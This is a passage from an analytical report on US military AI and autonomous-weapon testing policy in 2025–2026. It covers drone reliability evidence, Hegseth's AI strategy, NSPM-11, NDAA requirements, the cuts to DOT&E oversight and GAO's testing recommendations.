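Records of wrongful attacks are even poorer. A record of 2,302 missions without a wrongful attack supports a rate below one in 1,000, at 90% confidence, only if observers would notice every such attack. If they would notice only one in ten, it supports only a rate below one in 100. Hardly any cases have been documented among tens of thousands of guided drones. This could be because the software rarely attacks the wrong thing, because nobody is counting the cases, or because pilots still choose most of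 the targets.

Lessons from one war may not apply to the next. The X2 suited the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and failed in Ukraine. Software trained to find Russian trucks on Ukrainian roads may do badly over the sea near Taiwan, where the targets, weather and jammers would be different. The Australian Army Research Centre describes countries' learning from Ukraine's drone war as unstructured and fragmented, so the lessons that do apply may not reach the people who need them.

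Combat testing also endangers people who never agreed to take part. According to Kryzhanivska, some analysts believe Russia's daytime raids in late 2026 served partly to train and calibrate its autonomous systems. Investigators could study the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia because it came down in a Ukrainian-controlled city. When a drone makes a similar mistake behind enemy lines, the side that launched it may never find out.

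## 2025 to December 2026: the Pentagon's speed policy and its testing office

Ukraine's drone makers kept revising their software during the war, and the Pentagon's leaders wanted American forces to adapt as quickly. Starting in May 2025, they cut the staff of DOT&E, the independent office that oversees operational tests. They also ordered officials to adopt AI faster and began planning a new command for autonomous weapons.

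### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum to the department's commanders and agency heads, on 9 January 2026. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told them to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word, but he used it in a passage about how fast the department learns and adopts AI, so he may have meant agreement among its offices. With either meaning, he wanted officials to act before they had settled every doubt.

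He ordered the Pentagon's AI office to get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing models. The order covers large general-purpose models, like the one Central Command used to rank targets in Iran, but probably not the small programs that steer attack drones.

In thirty days, a team running ten live trials a week, as in the earlier example, could demonstrate only about 95% reliability, even if every trial succeeded. Automated tests on stored cases run much faster, but they cannot show whether a tired analyst would notice a wrong answer.

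Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate where they slow experiments and fielding. He set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is not a law, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the directive has its own waiver process.

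Officials were to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In the calculation given earlier, a service should field a weapon now if 60 × *q* is greater than *w* × *C*, where *q* is the chance of war within two years, *w* is the chance of a serious peacetime incident and *C* is the cost of that incident. Acting as if at war means setting *q* to 1. If *w* is 8%, the calculation then favors early fielding unless an incident would cost more than 750 points, over seven times the wartime value of a perfect weapon. If the real chance of war is 10%, that limit falls to 75 points.

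The strategy also determines what officials will measure. Hegseth asked for figures on how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and for a benchmark of models' "objectivity". He did not ask for an error rate. The usage figures would probably reveal a failure to function, because people stop using tools that don't work, but they might not reveal a wrongful action.

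Parts of the strategy could improve testing. One of its seven priority projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to build better simulations and tie them more closely to development and operations. Hegseth also wanted developers to collect feedback from operators "within days not years", much as Helsing's engineers do in their chat with Ukrainian soldiers.

### NSPM-11

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, which ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, puts more emphasis on assurance. In it, Trump told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to test it rigorously and make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

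The memorandum defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure", under given conditions. The AGREE report of 1957 used almost the same words but defined reliability as a probability. Almost every complex system fails sometimes, so officials applying Trump's definition still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to send White House officials standard methods for testing AI, parts of which may be classified. He also asked for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress pays for it.

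Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of giving only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. But if agencies carried out the testing orders in full, they would do more to assure AI than the January strategy called for.

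### What Congress has required

Hegseth's board cannot waive a law, so the firmest limits come from Congress, which sets defence policy each year through a National Defense Authorization Act. Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains the act's main provisions on AI.

| What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
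|---|---|
| Tell Congress about any waiver of Directive 3000.09, with the reasons and expected duration | 30 days after the waiver |
| Set up a team to assess the AI models it uses | 1 June 2026 |
| Report on its policy for advanced AI | 31 January 2027 |
| Finish a standard method for assessing models | 1 June 2027 |
| Finish assessing its major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

These provisions mostly require the Pentagon to explain its decisions. It can still waive the review of an autonomous weapon, and the act sets no minimum reliability. But the notice of a waiver must be unclassified, which could make public some of what the Pentagon refused to discuss in 2023.

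The assessments will also come late. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target, it could replace its models several times before it has a standard method for assessing them. The act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a targeting tool for one small headquarters might not qualify.

Basumallik and colleagues point to another provision that conflicts with the January strategy. It requires the Pentagon to weigh the harm of slowing AI down against the security risks when it writes security rules for AI suppliers. Hegseth had already announced that he thought slowing down was the greater danger.

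Congress was considering further measures for fiscal year 2027. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Such a repository would have been useful to the Army after 1991, when reports that Patriot had nearly fired on friendly aircraft remained anecdotal. A House Armed Services Committee proposal would set up regional test centres and a central register of test facilities, including private and academic ones, that the services could use.

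### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. That one-year request was three times what the Pentagon had planned to spend on the Third Offset over five years.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct operations. Unlike most of the others, it would also have some of the powers of a military service, so it could spread drones and robots across the forces.

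Hegseth named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army defeated the French with what he called "a new technology — the longbow". That description fits the usual idea of an offset, but English archers had already used the longbow to win at Crécy in 1346, so by Agincourt it had been used in combat for decades.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the schedule that the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued on 30 November:

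- Send guidance to the forces, and instructions on careers in robotics to the services, by 4 December 2026.
- Consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December.
- Send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027.
- Reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

Congress must pass a law to create a combatant command of this kind. West and Strasiser wrote that if it does not, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

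None of these milestones concerns testing. In an open letter in October, West and Strasiser wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they plan to judge success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a solution that the forces can use in large numbers. That could include reliability if they count a solution only once it works, but if they count it on delivery, a drone that fails a month later would still count as a success.

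DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's version of the command would have special powers over testing. These powers could bring ordinary users into tests earlier. They could also make the people who buy a weapon responsible for judging it, which President Nixon's panel warned against in 1970.

Former defence officials have also criticised the purchasing plans, telling The Intercept that the command was ripe for waste and fraud, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command has not bought anything yet, so this is a prediction.

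### Fewer people to oversee the tests

Hegseth had already reduced independent oversight. On 27 May 2025 he ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law did not require and cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. The office regained some posts and had 45 by January 2026.

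GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* on 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, could no longer oversee tests as broadly or as deeply as before. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266.

| | Before the cuts | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |
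| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | 173 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The last row assumes the list stayed at 173 and leaves out military staff and contractors. Even so, the office had fewer programmes to watch but almost twice as many for each civilian post.

The fall of 92 programmes includes some that had finished testing and others that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged (Military Times, 2026), so it does not show how many weapons escaped scrutiny. In some cases, DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee the programme. The loss of staff may have influenced some of those decisions, but GAO did not establish how many.

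The figures are more worrying for the middle tier of acquisition, the faster route for prototyping and fielding. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The law does not list these programmes among those DOT&E must oversee. Some DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 still requires tests of an autonomous weapon that takes this route, but an independent office might not review the results.

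The remaining staff had to cover subjects they did not know well. Military Times mentions gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the kind of jamming that ruined the Skydio X2's reputation in Ukraine. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The cuts removed DOT&E's senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals. A mid-level official finds it harder to tell a general that his weapon has failed. The office also closed two directorates, including one that had covered emerging technologies, though a larger share of its new posts went to cyber and space.

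### The case for accepting more risk

Hegseth's case starts with how slowly American weapons programmes deliver. In June 2025 GAO found that the expected average time for 79 major programmes to deliver a first usable version was about 12 years, up from ten in 2019. Senators from both parties share the concern, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the Pentagon for its "lagging pace" in buying new technology and for learning slowly from current wars.

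In November 2025 Hegseth said the Pentagon would accept more "acquisition risk" to reduce "operational risk", according to Military Times. Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon spends money on something that turns out badly. Operational risk is the chance that troops lose a battle or die, perhaps because a weapon they needed was still being tested or never reached them.

He argued that much of DOT&E's work was redundant and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services' own testers still do most of the testing. Under the new policy, the Pentagon would also give equipment to operators early and quickly fix the problems they find. Ukraine's experience supports this approach for cheap drones.

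The argument is stronger for AI models than for most hardware, because each new model is usually better than the last. A force that spends a year testing one model may keep using an older, worse one in the meantime. The White House memorandum adds that America's competitors are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight, although Chinese military writers worry more about unreliable AI than this claim suggests.

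### What the critics answer

In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and complained that the Pentagon had never produced an analysis to justify them (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress had also asked DOT&E for a report on the effects of the reorganization, which the office had not delivered as of May.

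Warren and her colleagues also objected that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Those reports had let outsiders compare what the services claimed about a weapon with what testers found. The fiscal year 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, and they argued that he was not doing so.

The $300 million annual saving is modest next to what a bad weapon can cost. The government spent $1.8 billion, in 1980s dollars, on the Sergeant York gun before DOT&E's findings helped to end the programme. Avoiding one such loss would be worth at least six years of the savings. But DOT&E does not stop a programme that expensive every six years, and a smaller office might still have caught the Sergeant York's problems.

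Hegseth's two kinds of risk are also hard to separate. A failure on the test range mostly costs the service money, but if it skips range testing, an acquisition risk can become an operational one because the weapon may fail in battle. Accepting more acquisition risk to reduce operational risk works only if troops find the faults while a failure would still do little harm, or if even a flawed weapon is much better than what they already have.

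*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions. The group presents this as a way to keep forces effective, since autonomy brings operational risks along with its advantages. But the history of Patriot suggests that such a law would also need to cover training.

No one has yet identified a weapon that reached troops with a dangerous fault because of the DOT&E cuts. GAO described a higher risk of "undocumented" shortfalls, but its evidence came largely from staff who had lost colleagues and had reason to defend their office. Few weapons could have gone from weaker testing to combat in so short a time. With fewer people looking for faults, the lack of reported faults is also weaker evidence that weapons are safe than it would have been in 2024.

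### Whether testing causes the delays

Cutting tests should speed up weapons programmes if testing is what delays them. In 2011, DOT&E and the Pentagon's acquisition office examined this by studying 67 major programmes that had fallen behind schedule. In 56 of them (84%), the system had performed badly in tests and needed more work. Only eight had trouble running the tests themselves, for example because a range was not available, and none was late for that reason alone.

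DOT&E had a stake in this result, but the acquisition office, which had less reason to protect testers, also took part in the study. The study also counted only delays beyond the planned schedule. If a programme plans two years of testing and finishes on time, that counts as no delay, even though troops wait two years for the tests. The study is therefore good evidence that tests mostly reveal existing problems, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon could not safely shorten testing.

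GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a separate report published that December, reached a similar conclusion. It compared testing to the "canary in the coal mine". Officials win approval for a programme with optimistic assumptions about cost, schedule and performance, and those assumptions often fail in testing.

The same report describes one delay that testers did cause. Air Force test officials said that they had traditionally shared their findings only after signing the final report, so engineers waited to learn about faults that testers had already found. The Air Force could fix this by sharing findings earlier, without cutting any tests.

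### Testing earlier and more often

GAO therefore disagrees with both the Pentagon's old practice and the idea that less oversight will solve the problem. It wants testers to help plan a programme from the start, test successive versions, and keep asking users what they need. It also wants testers to have access to "digital twins", computer models that match a particular system closely enough for testers to try out changes on them. Jake Steckler of the Carnegie Endowment also favours earlier, repeated and better-equipped testing.

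Suppose an early test takes three months, and fixing a serious fault found then takes another three. If nobody finds the fault until the final operational test, redesigning the weapon and refitting the copies already built takes 18 months. With a 50% chance of such a fault, the early test adds an average of 4.5 months, and skipping it adds nine. The early test saves time on average whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%, which is likely for a new design and less likely for a small change to an old one.

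A late software correction might take only a month, in which case the three-month test never saves time, however likely the fault is. The reason to run it is to prevent the harm the software could do before it is corrected. Developers can also make the test much shorter with simulations, which the Army already uses to try vehicles in weather that its test ranges don't have that day.

GAO found that Pentagon policy supported early and repeated testing for software and urgent purchases, but largely not for major programmes or the middle tier, where most of the money goes. It reviewed documents from eight programmes and found no evidence that they had used these practices. One reason was that testers often depend on each programme to pay for digital tools.

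The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter from Warren's office, it had not yet addressed any of them. Hegseth's reforms of November 2025 overlap with GAO's advice, since he ordered better test facilities and a more adaptable approach. But he also ordered less test oversight, and involving testers early takes more of their time, because they have to follow a programme for years instead of arriving at the end.

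### Buying models that other people build

The Pentagon also depends on evidence from its suppliers. It cannot dictate terms to them as it did to chipmakers in the early 1960s, because companies that sell frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) have many other customers.

Millions of commercial users find faults in these models quickly, as Perry expected commercial buyers to do for chips in 1994. But most of them use the models to write emails or computer code, so their experience is little evidence of how often a model misreads an intelligence report or suggests the wrong building as a target.

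The January strategy required officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. In February the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

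Here a supplier wanted stricter limits than the buyer did, the reverse of the Minuteman programme, in which the buyer had imposed strict conditions on reluctant suppliers. Limits on use are part of assurance, and a model's maker probably knows its weaknesses better than anyone. But the maker may know little about a classified operation, and if it withdrew a model during a war, every unit that relied on the model would lose it at the same time. American forces used Claude in the Iran campaign, which began at the end of that month, so the Pentagon evidently could not replace it immediately.

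NSPM-11 is partly an attempt to regain leverage. Trump told agencies to buy from several suppliers and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, even if they are only subcontractors. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client advisory, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), predicts that the policies will become contract requirements. Losing a contract matters less to a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, and testers have another model to check for each additional supplier.

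The Pentagon could use what leverage it has to ask suppliers for evidence, such as test records, a list of known failures and notice of every change. NSPM-11 partly provides for this by requiring contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially changing a model without the government's knowledge and approval, so a version that testers have checked should stay the same. But the January strategy rewards suppliers for delivering a new version within 30 days of its release, and each new version needs its own tests.
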